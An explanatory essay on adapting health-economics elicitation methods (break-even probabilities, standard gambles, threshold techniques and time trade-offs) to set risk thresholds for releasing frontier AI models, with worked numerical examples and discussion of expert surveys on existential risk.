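# Eliciting risk trade-offs from experts to set AI deployment thresholds

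## What a deployment threshold asks of experts

Risk trade-off elicitation uses interviews and surveys to find out how much risk of harm people will accept in return for a benefit. Most of the methods come from health economics and decision analysis, where researchers use them to compare medical treatments. The answers could also help to set a deployment threshold for an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A deployment threshold is a limit, fixed in advance, beyond which the developer either holds the system back or adds further safeguards before release.

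Suppose a company must decide whether to release a newly trained model that would be useful to many people but might also help a few of them do serious damage. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out that the company cannot release the model without accepting some risk. Their example is a release that brings a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the system's instructions. Whether 0.01% is a lot depends on how much damage the weapon would do and how much good the release would do, neither of which the percentage measures.

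So the decision depends on a belief about how likely release is to lead to the harm, and a value judgement about how bad that harm is relative to the benefit. Two people can agree on the 0.01% probability and still disagree about the release, because only one of them thinks the benefit is worth the risk. Doctors make both kinds of judgement every day. *How do physicians decide to treat* describes a physician whose patient has a sore throat. She has to estimate the probability of a streptococcal infection and decide whether the benefits of an antibiotic outweigh its harms. She usually does both by intuition, whereas decision analysts write the two judgements down separately and combine them with a formula.

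### The break-even probability

The formula requires a number for how good or bad each outcome is, which decision analysts call its utility. In health research, the scale typically runs from 0 for death to 1 for perfect health (Morimoto and Fukui, 2007, *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*). The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by that outcome's probability. A respondent reaches her indifference point when two options are equally good for her.

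For a release decision, give no deployment a value of 0, safe deployment a value of +B and harmful deployment a value of −L. If p is the probability of harm, then

expected value of deploying = (1 − p)B − pL.

Deploying beats not deploying when this is above zero, that is, when B is larger than p(B + L). Dividing through gives the rule:

deploy if p < B / (B + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If the harm is 99 times as bad as the benefit is good, we can set B to 1 and L to 99, which gives a break-even probability of 1/100, or 1%. At 1%, the expected gain (0.99 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.01 × 99). At 0.5%, deployment has an expected net gain of 0.5, and at 2% it has an expected net loss of 1.

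The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B. Multiplying both by ten leaves it unchanged, so nobody has to find an absolute unit for catastrophe. The same formula gives the ratio when the threshold is known. A respondent who is indifferent at 1% has implied that the harm is 99 times as bad as the benefit is good, whether or not she would have put it that way. Asking about odds can therefore elicit a value judgement.

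When the harm L is much larger than the benefit B, the break-even probability is roughly B/L. Someone who thinks the harm is 999 times as large as the benefit, rather than 99 times, should set the limit at 0.1% instead of 1%. A tenfold disagreement about severity therefore matters about as much as a tenfold disagreement about probability, and better forecasts of p would not resolve the disagreement about severity.

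The value −L covers the whole harmful outcome, including any benefit that arrives anyway. A respondent may instead picture the full benefit arriving either way, with a separate damage D on top in the harmful case. Then D equals B + L, and the break-even probability is B/D. Mistaking D for L makes a trivial difference for severe harms, but if the damage is only twice the size of the benefit, an analyst would report a break-even of 33% when the correct figure is 50%. The zero for not deploying also needs a careful definition, since the world without the release has risks of its own. For harms that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer thresholds on the absolute rather than relative increase in risk that AI causes.

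The formula breaks down for extreme losses. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on structured arguments for the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), observes that if a deployment had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. As L grows without limit, the break-even probability falls to zero, so the formula allows no nonzero risk. Anyone who would still release such a system has to put a finite value on the catastrophe or use another rule.

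*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) objects more broadly that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty, partly because it struggles with harms that nobody can quantify. That seems a good reason to avoid deciding by formula alone, but a weaker reason to leave the trade-off unstated. A company that weighs expected values and releases a model at an estimated 1% risk is acting as if the harm were at most 99 times as bad as the benefit is good, and it may be useful for the company to find out whether its staff believe this.

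### Deployment thresholds and operating thresholds

Medicine has a threshold formula so similar to this one that the two are easy to confuse. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the idea to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Let q be the probability of disease, G the gain from treating a patient who has it, and H the harm from treating a patient who does not. Treatment has the higher expected utility when qG exceeds (1 − q)H, which gives

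treat if q > H / (G + H).

If treating a patient who has the disease does nine times as much good as treating one who doesn't does harm, the doctor should treat at any probability of disease above 10%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with cancer. Malaria can kill quickly, so clinicians may treat it even when it is not very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that they want to be nearly certain of the cancer before giving it.

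The inequality points the other way from the release rule because p is the chance that release goes badly, whereas q is the chance that the patient needs treatment. A model that scores photographs of skin lesions could involve both decisions. The hospital would release the model into the clinic only if the risk of harm was below the deployment threshold. It would then refer each patient whose predicted probability of cancer was above an operating threshold. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* calls the operating threshold an "indifference point" as well, and notes that an analyst who has it doesn't need the four separate utilities for true and false positives and negatives.

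A deployment threshold for frontier AI can be a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm, or a capability threshold, which specifies what a model can do and which safeguards that requires. Under the risk threshold used in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes existing definitions as largely qualitative or capability-based. A capability threshold still reflects some view of how much risk is acceptable, but readers cannot recover that view from the wording because it includes neither probability nor severity.

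### What calibration can mean

Probabilities are well calibrated when they match observed frequencies. If a disease model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people to whom it assigns a 20% probability have the disease. We can test an expert the same way, by collecting the events they gave a 10% chance and counting how many happened. One event isn't enough, because events that a well-calibrated expert gives a 10% chance sometimes happen.

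Koessler and colleagues note that past incidents provide little data on the risks of frontier AI, so risk estimates have to depend on modelling and expert judgement, which are less reliable. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* lists over-confidence among experts' known failings as estimators and recommends formal procedures to counter it. Such procedures help, but *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study of a structured method in natural resource management, concludes that nobody can guarantee accurate or well-calibrated judgements. Still, events can be evidence against an expert's probability.

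Later events can't show that an expert's risk trade-off was mistaken. If she would accept a 1% chance of some harm for some benefit, and the harm then occurs, 1% may still have been the right limit for someone with her values. An analyst can only test whether her answers are consistent with each other, whether she repeats them when asked again, and whether the elicitation method has biased them in a known direction.

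Consistency is the easiest to check with the formula. Suppose an expert is indifferent at 1% for harm X, which puts X at 99 times the benefit. She also judges harm Y to be a tenth as bad as X, or 9.9 times the benefit. Her break-even probability for Y should then be 1/10.9, about 9%. If she answers 1% for Y too, at least one of her answers doesn't reflect her view, and the interviewer should ask her about them again.

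Bias from the method is harder to deal with, and it can be large. Morimoto and Fukui reviewed 164 articles that measured the utility of health states. They found that rating scales, on which people mark a point on a line, strongly tended to give the lowest values, and that the standard gamble, which asks what risk of death people would run for perfect health, strongly tended to give the highest. In one set of results, 60 healthy volunteers put moderate angina at 0.718 on a rating scale, 0.832 by the time trade-off, which asks how much life they would give up to be well, and about 0.90 by the gamble. With perfect health at 1, angina is a loss of 0.28 by rating and about 0.10 by gamble. If angina were the harm in a release decision with a much smaller benefit, the choice of method alone would change the break-even probability by a factor of nearly three. There is no independent measurement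 of how bad angina is to show which figure to use. The best an analyst can do is learn the direction of each method's bias and correct for it, or report results from more than one method.

So "calibrated" means less when applied to a trade-off. A respondent who passes every test has stable, coherent values that the method has not distorted much. Other people may reject those values without making a factual error.

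### Why experts, and on which question

Experts should be asked only for numbers that nobody can look up or measure. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) treats elicitation as a way to obtain subjective probability distributions on scientific and technical questions, and reserves it for cases where the best available research still leaves too little knowledge for a timely decision. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* calls formal elicitation one of the only options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence. A company with a finished model is in that situation because it will decide whether to release the model before anyone has long-run statistics on the harm.

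Even on uncertain questions of fact, credentials and peer recommendation do not correlate with the quality of people's judgements, according to Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*. They advise consulting a diverse group under a structured protocol instead of one eminent scientist. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends choosing people with substantive knowledge of the quantity and asking them about things they might observe directly. A biosecurity specialist may have seen how often trained staff fail at a particular laboratory step, but she cannot observe how many pandemic deaths a society should accept in exchange for faster drug discovery.

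This is the main reason to give technical experts more authority over the probability than over the value. Their training gives them evidence about p that other people lack, and it helps them describe the outcomes, such as how many people an attack might kill. But converting those deaths into a ratio of L to B depends on a view about whose interests count and how much, and the people who would bear the harm have at least as good a claim as experts to be heard on that. Hanea and colleagues accordingly restrict their advice to matters of fact, and quote a division of labour in which analysts take matters of value to decision makers or stakeholders. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the companies, already sets the acceptable frequency of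 catastrophic accidents.

The division is imperfect. *Managing value-laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment* argues that values play an important role inside risk assessment too, and that assessors should make them transparent and let affected parties inform them. An expert who rounds p up to be safe has put a value judgement into it. If the people who set L have also allowed for caution, it is counted twice in the decision.

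The reverse can also happen. Djulbegovic and colleagues stress that the classic threshold model requires probabilities and utilities to be independent, and show that doctors double count when they define a disease by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. Experts could make a similar mistake with AI. An expert asked how bad it would be if terrorists obtained instructions for a weapon might rate the harm lower because most groups would fail to build one. If p is already the probability of a completed attack, that failure rate is counted twice and the threshold is too lenient.

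An interviewer can guard against this by describing the harm as something that has already happened and supplying the probability in the question, so that the respondent has nothing to forecast. In the standard gamble, the interviewer does this and varies the odds until the respondent is indifferent.

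## The standard gamble and the maximum acceptable risk

A standard gamble needs three outcomes: a best one, a worst one, and one in between that the interviewer wants to value. In health research these are usually perfect health, immediate death and some illness. The respondent chooses between living with the illness for certain and taking a treatment that will either cure her or kill her. If she takes the treatment at a 1% risk of death, the interviewer raises the risk, and if she refuses at 50%, the interviewer lowers it, until she finds the two options equally good. The chance of a cure at that point is the utility of the illness.

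YHEC's *Standard gamble* (2016), a short entry by a health economics consultancy, gives the example of someone who is indifferent between living with her illness and taking a gamble with a 75% chance of being cured and a 25% chance of dying. Her illness has a utility of 0.75, so ten years with it are worth 7.5 years in full health. Her answer also means that she would accept a risk of death of up to 25% to be cured. This is her maximum acceptable risk, the highest probability of a stated harm that she accepts for a stated benefit.

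The standard gamble can also be used for outcomes other than health. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) gave 300 people in the UK short descriptions of whole lives, covering work, relationships and fitness. In the gambles about personal risk, participants chose between one of these lives for certain and a chance of a better or worse one, or in some cases death. Most were risk-averse, and they were more averse to inequality across society than to risk for themselves. So an interviewer who asks about releasing an AI system should probably say whether the respondent is choosing for herself or for a population.

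### Why the indifference point is a utility

The method rests on axioms about a person's choices that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Under these axioms, she can compare any two options (completeness), and her rankings never go in a circle (transitivity). If she ranks an outcome M between the best and the worst, then for some value of s she finds M exactly as good as a gamble with chance s of the best outcome and the worst otherwise (continuity). Replacing M with that gamble in any larger decision doesn't change what she prefers (independence, or substitutability).

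Textbooks often list two more conditions. She prefers a higher chance of the best outcome to a lower one (monotonicity), and she cares only about the final probabilities, however many stages a gamble has (decomposability).

Now suppose a policy leads to M with probability q and to another outcome, N, with probability 1 − q. She finds M as good as a chance s of the best outcome, and N as good as a chance t. By substitutability, the policy is as good as a two-stage gamble that starts with M or N and replaces each with its equivalent. By decomposability, all that matters about this gamble is the overall chance of the best outcome, which is

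qs + (1 − q)t.

By monotonicity, she should choose the policy that makes this number largest. The number is the average of s and t, weighted by probability, so s and t work as utilities on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1.

Real respondents break these conditions. According to YHEC, the method is limited because respondents have to interpret complex probabilities and because the calculation assumes they have no bias towards certain outcomes. If a respondent overweights small chances, or minds losses more than she values equal gains, her answer reflects her attitude to the odds as well as her view of M.

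### A release gamble from first question to last

In a deployment decision, the best outcome is a safe release, the worst is a release that causes the stated harm, and the certain option is not releasing. The interviewer raises the probability of harm, p, until the respondent is indifferent between releasing and not releasing, at some value p\*. The utility of not releasing is then 1 − p\*, the chance of the best outcome.

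The break-even formula put a safe release at B, no release at 0 and a harmful one at −L, so not releasing lies L above the worst outcome on a scale of length B + L. Its utility is therefore L / (B + L), which gives

1 − p\* = L / (B + L), and so p\* = B / (B + L).

The maximum acceptable risk is the break-even probability.

Suppose the respondent is a security engineer. The benefit is a coding assistant that saves each of 100,000 programmers an hour a week for a year. The harm is a cyberattack, made possible by the assistant, that shuts down a region's hospital computers and leads to 300 deaths. If the attack happens, it happens on the first day and the company withdraws the assistant, so the programmers gain nothing. If the company doesn't release the assistant, there is no benefit and no attack. The engineer takes the probability in each question as given.

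| Question | Chance of the attack after release | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | Release |
| 2 | 100% | Hold back |
| 3 | 1% | Release |
| 4 | 50% | Hold back |
| 5 | 2% | Release |
| 6 | 10% | Hold back |
| 7 | 3% | Release |
| 8 | 5% | Hold back |
| 9 | 4% | Cannot choose |

The first two questions only test whether she has understood the task. Her indifference point is 4%, so not releasing has a utility of 0.96, and the attack is 0.96/0.04 = 24 times as bad as the benefit is good. The interviewer should read this ratio back to her, since she has probably never thought about it, and let her change her answers if it seems wrong to her.

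A second gamble can check the engineer's answer to the first. If the assistant would help only half as many programmers, and she agrees that this halves the benefit, then the attack is 48 times as bad as the benefit is good. Her maximum acceptable risk should fall to 1/49, or about 2%. If she says 4% again, she may be giving a number that sounds tolerable for an attack on hospitals, whatever the benefit. Cooper and colleagues handled such conflicts sensibly, by letting participants who rated a clearly better life below a worse one either revise the rating or explain it.

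### Search procedures and the threshold technique

The engineer's interviewer used a ping-pong search, which alternates between high and low probabilities and closes in on the indifference point. In a titration, the interviewer moves in one direction, say from 0% upwards in equal steps, and stops when the respondent changes her choice. A choice list shows all the probabilities in a column, and the respondent marks her preference in each row. A list is easy to put in an online survey, but it only shows that the switch lies between two rows, so the analyst has to estimate the exact point. The starting point can affect the answer in any of these procedures.

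King, Tsevat and Roberts (2009), in *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health*, used a ping-pong search with 165 patients who had cerebral aneurysms, which are weak spots in the arteries of the brain. The patients chose between their current health and an imaginary treatment that would bring either perfect health or death. A computer showed the risk of death, adjustable in steps of 1%, by blackening that share of 100 faces. Twenty patients had difficulty with at least one of the study's four valuation tasks.

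The average utility of current health was 0.78, so on average the patients would accept up to a 22% risk of immediate death. But the median utility was 0.86, which corresponds to a 14% risk, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 3% to 30%. A threshold set at the average would therefore expose most of these patients to more risk than they would accept. Anyone who uses standard gambles to set a deployment threshold has to decide how to handle this spread.

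Researchers who study the benefits and risks of medical treatments often use the threshold technique, which is closely related to the standard gamble. The interviewer describes the current treatment and an alternative, fixes the benefit of the alternative, and raises one of its risks until the respondent switches back to the current treatment. The extra risk at that point is her maximum acceptable risk. Neither option has to be certain, and the analyst can report the answer without converting it into a utility. The interviewer can also fix the risk and reduce the benefit to find the minimum benefit the respondent requires.

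Devereaux and colleagues used the technique with patients and physicians who were considering drugs for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Without a drug, the risk over two years was 12% for a stroke and 3% for severe bleeding. In one exercise, the blood thinner warfarin reduced the stroke risk to 4%, and the interviewer varied the bleeding risk, starting at 25%. A respondent who switched at 15% would have accepted a 12-point increase in bleeding risk for an 8-point reduction in stroke risk. The physicians would accept less extra bleeding than the patients for the same protection. This is some evidence against assuming that experts would make the same trade-offs as the people at risk.

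The threshold technique may suit AI releases better than the standard gamble, because withholding a model rarely removes the risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious cyberattack is 3% without the model, and a respondent stops favouring release once the model would raise it to 5%. Her maximum acceptable risk is an increase of 2 percentage points. Koessler and colleagues prefer this form of limit for such harms. The US Food and Drug Administration has already used evidence from a threshold study, when it widened the approved uses of home haemodialysis.

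### Very small probabilities

The software that King and colleagues used had no setting between 0% and 1%. This hardly matters if patients accept a risk of 14%. But a respondent considering a catastrophe might have a limit of 1 in 10,000, which is a hundredth of one face on a grid of 100 faces. The interviewer could show 10,000 faces and blacken one, but most people probably can't feel the difference between that and 1 in 100,000, even though the lower limit implies that the harm is ten times as severe.

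A choice list with rows at 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on at least reminds respondents that such numbers differ, but the gaps between rows are so wide that the result depends heavily on which midpoint is used. If someone switches between 0.1% and 1%, the ordinary midpoint is 0.55%, which makes the harm about 181 times as bad as the benefit is good. The geometric mean is 0.32%, which gives a ratio of about 315, and is a more natural midpoint because each row is a tenth of the last.

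Chaining avoids the tiny probability by going through an intermediate harm. Call the intermediate harm M and the catastrophe L. The interviewer first offers a release with a chance p₁ of M. If the respondent is indifferent, M is (1 − p₁)/p₁ times as bad as the benefit is good. The interviewer then asks her to choose between M for certain and a gamble that has a chance p₂ of L and otherwise leaves things as they are. If she is indifferent, M is as bad as p₂ × L. Putting the answers together,

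L / B = (1 − p₁) / (p₁p₂).

Suppose she accepts a 2% chance of M for the benefit, and would run a 1% chance of the catastrophe to escape M. Then M is 49 times as bad as the benefit is good, and the catastrophe is 100 times as bad as M. The ratio of L to B is 4,900, and the break-even probability is 1/4,901, or about 0.02%. She has reached this figure without considering any probability below 1%.

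The drawback is that her errors multiply. If both of her answers are twice as high as they should be, the break-even probability is about four times too high, and a longer chain would make this worse. Her second choice, between a certain disaster and a chance of a much larger one, is also unpleasant, and some respondents may refuse to make it. If she satisfied the axioms, every intermediate harm would lead to the same final number, so an interviewer can check her answers by building a second chain through a different harm and comparing the results.

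### Pathfinder

Heckerman and his colleagues built Pathfinder, an early expert system that diagnosed diseases of the lymph nodes. In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (written in 1988 and put online in 2013), Heckerman (2013) compared three ways for the system to reason about uncertain evidence. Because some misdiagnoses are far more harmful than others, he needed a utility for every combination of true disease and diagnosis, on a scale that ran from a few wasted weeks of antibiotics to almost certain death.

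With 51 diseases, there were 2,601 combinations. The pathologist who had supplied Pathfinder's medical knowledge also supplied the utilities. He grouped diseases with the same treatment and prognosis, which left 26 groups and 676 combinations. For most of these, he started from a similar combination he had already valued and adjusted for the difference.

The pathologist's first answers reflected his professional concerns. He wanted to distinguish diseases with identical treatments because doing so helps research, and he cared about professional embarrassment and legal liability. Heckerman asked him to ignore all this and imagine that he had the disease himself. People who work for an AI developer have similar reasons to value a release differently from the people it affects. An interviewer would have to tell them whether bad publicity, lawsuits and damage to their own careers count as part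 of the harm.

For serious outcomes, Heckerman in effect used a standard gamble. He asked what probability of immediate, painless death the expert would accept to escape the disease and the wrong diagnosis and be healthy again. For minor outcomes the acceptable probability would have been tiny, so he asked how much money the expert would pay and then converted that amount into a risk of death.

To relate money to the risk of death, Heckerman used a model by the decision analyst Ronald Howard. In this model, the price a person wants for accepting a risk is proportional to the risk only when the risk is small, typically below 1 in 1,000. Above some larger probability of death, no amount of money is enough. Heckerman used the model to avoid a paradox. If the price were always proportional to the risk, someone who wants $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death should agree to be killed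 for $10 million.

For small risks, the expert valued his life at $10 million, or $10 per micromort (a one-in-a-million chance of death). He would pay $100 to avoid several weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, so the antibiotics were as bad as 10 micromorts. This comparison depends on the dollar value of a micromort, which is its least reliable part. To find that value, Heckerman asked what the expert would pay to avoid risks of death between 1 in 20 and 1 in 1,000. In Howard's model, the price is proportional to the risk below a certain limit, and these risks are at or above it. The answers agreed with a single rate to within a factor of two, but they are still a poor test of how the expert felt about a one-in-a-million risk.

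Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991) describes a later version of the exercise in which the median answer was $20 million. At that rate, the same antibiotics would count as only 5 micromorts. The values of the serious outcomes would not change, because the expert had given them directly as risks of death. So an error in the exchange rate changes the comparison between minor and major harms, which the common unit was meant to allow.

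The later version covered about 60 diseases and took around 60 hours. The expert avoided more than 80% of the direct assessments by valuing parts separately, such as the disease when correctly treated, a delay in treatment, and unnecessary treatment. About halfway through, he said, "The dollar is forcing me to think very carefully!" Having to quantify how bad the diseases were to have led him to substantially revise the ranking he had given in the earlier exercise.

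The common unit made the results much easier to act on. Two versions of Pathfinder scored 7.99 and 8.94 when the expert rated their accuracy from 0 to 10, and it is hard to say whether such a difference is worth paying for. The harm from imperfect diagnoses averaged 340 micromorts per patient with the older version and 16 with the newer one. At $20 per micromort, Heckerman valued the improvement at about $6,000 per case, so the 40 extra hours of work on the newer version would pay for themselves after three cases. At $10 per micromort, it would have taken five cases. The averages depend on a handful of patients, however, because the older version already chose the best diagnosis in 47 of 53 cases and the newer one in 50.

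Howard's result that no sum of money compensates for a large enough risk of death also follows from the break-even formula, if money can do a person only so much good. When B has an upper limit, B / (B + L) has one too. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows how much this assumption matters for AI by calculating, rather than eliciting, how much existential risk (a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth. With realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might give up the technology altogether if some risk remained. This can change only if utility rises without limit as consumption grows. An interviewer could test for such a limit by offering larger and larger benefits and seeing whether the respondent's maximum acceptable risk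 levels off.

### Gambles that AI researchers have offered

No published study appears to have given AI researchers a standard gamble about a release. Surveys have asked about their beliefs instead. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

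The closest thing to a gamble is in the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's February 2023 blog post, *Should GPT exist?* He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 0.02. If we treat this as his indifference point, he thinks the catastrophe is 49 times as bad as the answers are good.

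Some readers took the 2% for a forecast, but Aaronson explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that it wasn't one. He then gave a forecast, also around 2%, for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. The two numbers measure different things and match by coincidence.

The benefit in the gamble has also changed in retelling. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) presents the 2% as the extinction risk below which Aaronson would not halt AI development, on the grounds that AI might save us from other dangers. Someone could reasonably accept more risk for rescue from nuclear war or climate change than for the answers to deep questions offered in the original gamble.

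Häggström imagines a taxi driver who proposes to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing the passenger, his family and the driver. Everyone refuses, but this shows only that their maximum acceptable risk is below 1%. To find the indifference point, the driver would have to keep lowering the risk. Most passengers would eventually agree, since people accept small risks in traffic every day to save time. Häggström would not object at a probability of 10⁻³⁰. For AI, he declines to name his limit, except to say that it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages.

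A structured gamble would have to specify what happens without AI. Aaronson had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century well above 2% even before AI. If his 2% were the total risk after accepting the gamble, he would gladly take it for no other benefit, because it would lower his risk. The 2% makes sense only as an addition to the background risk, over a period he didn't state. The interviewer would also need to find the risk at which he is indifferent between accepting and refusing the gamble, and "might be as high as" is closer to an upper bound.

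Whoever writes the gamble would also have to specify how many releases it covers. Häggström warns that a developer who thinks a 2% risk is acceptable for one model could accept it again for the next, and that other companies could do the same. If each release carried an independent 2% risk of human extinction, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. A respondent who meant 2% as her limit for all 35 together would have to limit each release to about 0.06%.

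## The time trade-off and the price of delay

In a time trade-off, people say how much time they would give up, so they don't have to weigh the difficult probabilities of a standard gamble. Time is also a natural unit for decisions about AI, because a company worried about a model can postpone its release instead of cancelling it, and then has to decide how long a delay the extra safety is worth.

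### How the health version works

In the usual task, which Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015), in *The time horizon matters*, describe, the respondent chooses between T years with an illness and t years in full health, with death at the end of either. The interviewer varies t until she cannot choose. If a year of illness is worth u and a healthy year is worth 1, the two lives are worth uT and t, so

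u = t / T.

Someone who finds seven healthy years as good as ten years with arthritis gives arthritis a utility of 0.7. The formula assumes that she would give up the same share of her time whether the task covered ten years or forty. Health economists call this assumption constant proportional trade-off.

In the ordinary task, a respondent who thinks a state is worse than death gives up all ten years, and her score cannot go below zero. Older ways of scoring such states often produced extremely negative values, which researchers then rescaled by arbitrary rules. In *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013) tested a method that adds a second task for these states. Everyone starts with the ordinary task. If a respondent would rather die at once than live for ten years in the state, the interviewer adds ten healthy years to the start of both options. She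 then chooses between x healthy years and ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state. The state's value is (x − 10)/10, where x is the number of years at which she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at six years, she would give up four healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, and the state scores −0.4. The lowest possible score is −1. The second task requires the further assumption that the healthy years don't change how she values the bad years after them.

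Janssen and colleagues had 121 people in Rotterdam value ten health states in face-to-face interviews. Almost all said the instructions were clear (98%) and the task easy to understand (95%), but 60% found it difficult to decide exactly where the two lives were equal. They took a median of seven steps and 68 seconds per state. In an earlier online study of a related task, the medians were four steps and 17 seconds, and many people rushed through and rated states that were clearly not severe as no better than death. The Rotterdam answers were more plausible, with mild states averaging above 0.90 and the worst state averaging −0.10. This is good evidence that people can do the task with an interviewer's help, but the online results suggest that it would work poorly in an online survey of busy experts.

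### What distorts the answers

The years a respondent gives up are the last ones, which matter less to her if she cares less about the distant future. Suppose she thinks a year of illness is worth 0.8 of a healthy year, but discounts the future at 5% a year. She would be indifferent between ten years of illness and about 7.6 healthy years, which gives a score of 0.76. If the task covered forty years of illness instead, she would be indifferent at 23.5 healthy years, and her score would fall to 0.59 even though her view of the illness had not changed.

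Matza and colleagues tested whether the time horizon matters. They interviewed members of the public in London about mild, moderate and severe arthritis of the hip. One version of the tasks covered ten years and the other 20 to 50 years, depending on how much longer the participant expected to live. In the first phase, 80 people did the ten-year time trade-off and 35 of them also did the longer version. In the second phase, 101 new people did both in random order. Each phase included standard gambles with the same two horizons.

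Utilities were lower with the longer horizon in 11 of 12 comparisons, although only five differences were statistically significant. In the second phase, the time trade-off value of moderate arthritis fell from 0.74 to 0.68 and that of severe arthritis from 0.39 to 0.33. Discounting would lower the time trade-off values, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the gamble values fell too. Both options in a gamble cover the same years, so discounting cancels out. Perhaps people find the thought of a year of pain worse when they have to imagine forty of them.

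The ten-year task was also bad at separating similar states. On a simple rating scale, 97.5% of the first group scored mild arthritis above moderate arthritis. Only 32.5% did so in the ten-year time trade-off, compared with 54.3% of those who did the longer one. In the second phase, the difference was in the same direction but smaller (51.5% and 62.4%) and not statistically significant. The ten-year task moved in steps of a whole year, so anyone who would have given up three months for one state and six for the other could not show it. The longer task's steps, two to five years, were the same proportion of its total length, so finer steps don't explain its advantage.

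Short illnesses cause a different problem. *Health-related quality of life anticipated with different management strategies* (Cheng, Teuffel and colleagues, 2011) studied children with cancer who develop a fever while chemotherapy has lowered their white blood cell count. The usual treatment is antibiotics in hospital, and the study aimed to value three alternatives that let the child spend some or all of the time at home. Respondents in a pilot could not make sense of the normal task for such a brief episode, so the researchers instead asked how much of the child's remaining life respondents would give up to switch from hospital care to each alternative. The median answer from 155 parents was zero weeks for all three. Among 43 patients aged 12 to 18, the medians were between 7 and 11 weeks.

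At least three-quarters of the parents would give up no time for early discharge. About half ranked hospital care first, so they had no reason to give up anything, but this doesn't explain the rest. The median parent would pay 50 Canadian dollars for early discharge, so roughly a quarter or more of the parents would pay money for it but would not trade a day of their child's life.

AI experts might also refuse to trade, either by rejecting any delay or by saying that no delay is long enough. Health researchers usually discard such answers. In *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, Stainer, Morgan and colleagues (2026) used the composite task to value a severe skin disease, and excluded anyone who would give up no time for any state or who gave every state the same value. That is reasonable when the states range from a few wounds to wounds over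 a quarter of the body, because a person who sees no difference has probably not engaged with the task. In a survey about releasing AI systems, the same rule could remove people who have thought hard about the question and concluded that the systems should never be released.

### A delay question for AI releases

The time trade-off can be adapted to measure a harm from AI in years of lost benefit. The version here is an illustration, not an established method. Suppose a company has a model for drug discovery that would bring a benefit b each year until a fixed date T years from now. If the company releases the model today, there is a probability p₁ of a catastrophe with value −L, which happens immediately and wipes out the benefit. If it waits d years to improve the safeguards, the probability falls to p₂, but those d years of benefit are lost. The interviewer supplies both probabilities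 and raises d until the expert cannot choose. With no discounting, her indifference means that

(1 − p₁)bT − p₁L = (1 − p₂)b(T − d) − p₂L,

and solving for the harm gives

L / b = d(1 − p₂) / (p₁ − p₂) − T.

A safe release today is worth B = bT, so the break-even probability, B / (B + L), becomes

p\* = (T / d) × (p₁ − p₂) / (1 − p₂).

If the horizon is 20 years and the expert would wait at most one year to cut the risk from 2% to 1%, then L/b is 0.99/0.01 − 20 = 79, so the catastrophe is as bad as 79 years of the benefit are good. The break-even probability is 20/99, or about 20%.

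She would delay release by at most a year to remove one percentage point of risk, and a year is a twentieth of the total benefit. This implies that she would accept a one-in-five chance of catastrophe if the only alternative were never to release the model, which is less cautious than a one-year delay may sound.

Suppose the same expert has said in a standard gamble that her maximum acceptable risk is 1%. That answer implies that the catastrophe is as bad as losing 99 × 20 = 1,980 years of benefit, 25 times the loss implied by her delay answer. If she means it, she should not want to release the model at 2%, and if she had to choose between releasing it now and later, she should prefer to wait the full 20 years. The two methods often disagree in health research too, but a gap between 1% and 20% is large enough that the interviewer should show her both results and ask her to explain her reasoning.

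She may not have believed in the 20 years. If she expects a better model to replace this one after a year, a one-year delay gives up the entire benefit. With T = 1, the formula gives a break-even probability of about 1%, which agrees with her gamble. She may also have been worried about something the question left out, such as a competitor releasing a more dangerous model in the meantime. A year of delay would then lose more than b, and the formula would understate how bad she thinks the catastrophe is. Discounting explains much less, since discounting both benefits and harms at 5% a year only lowers the break-even probability from 20% to about 14%.

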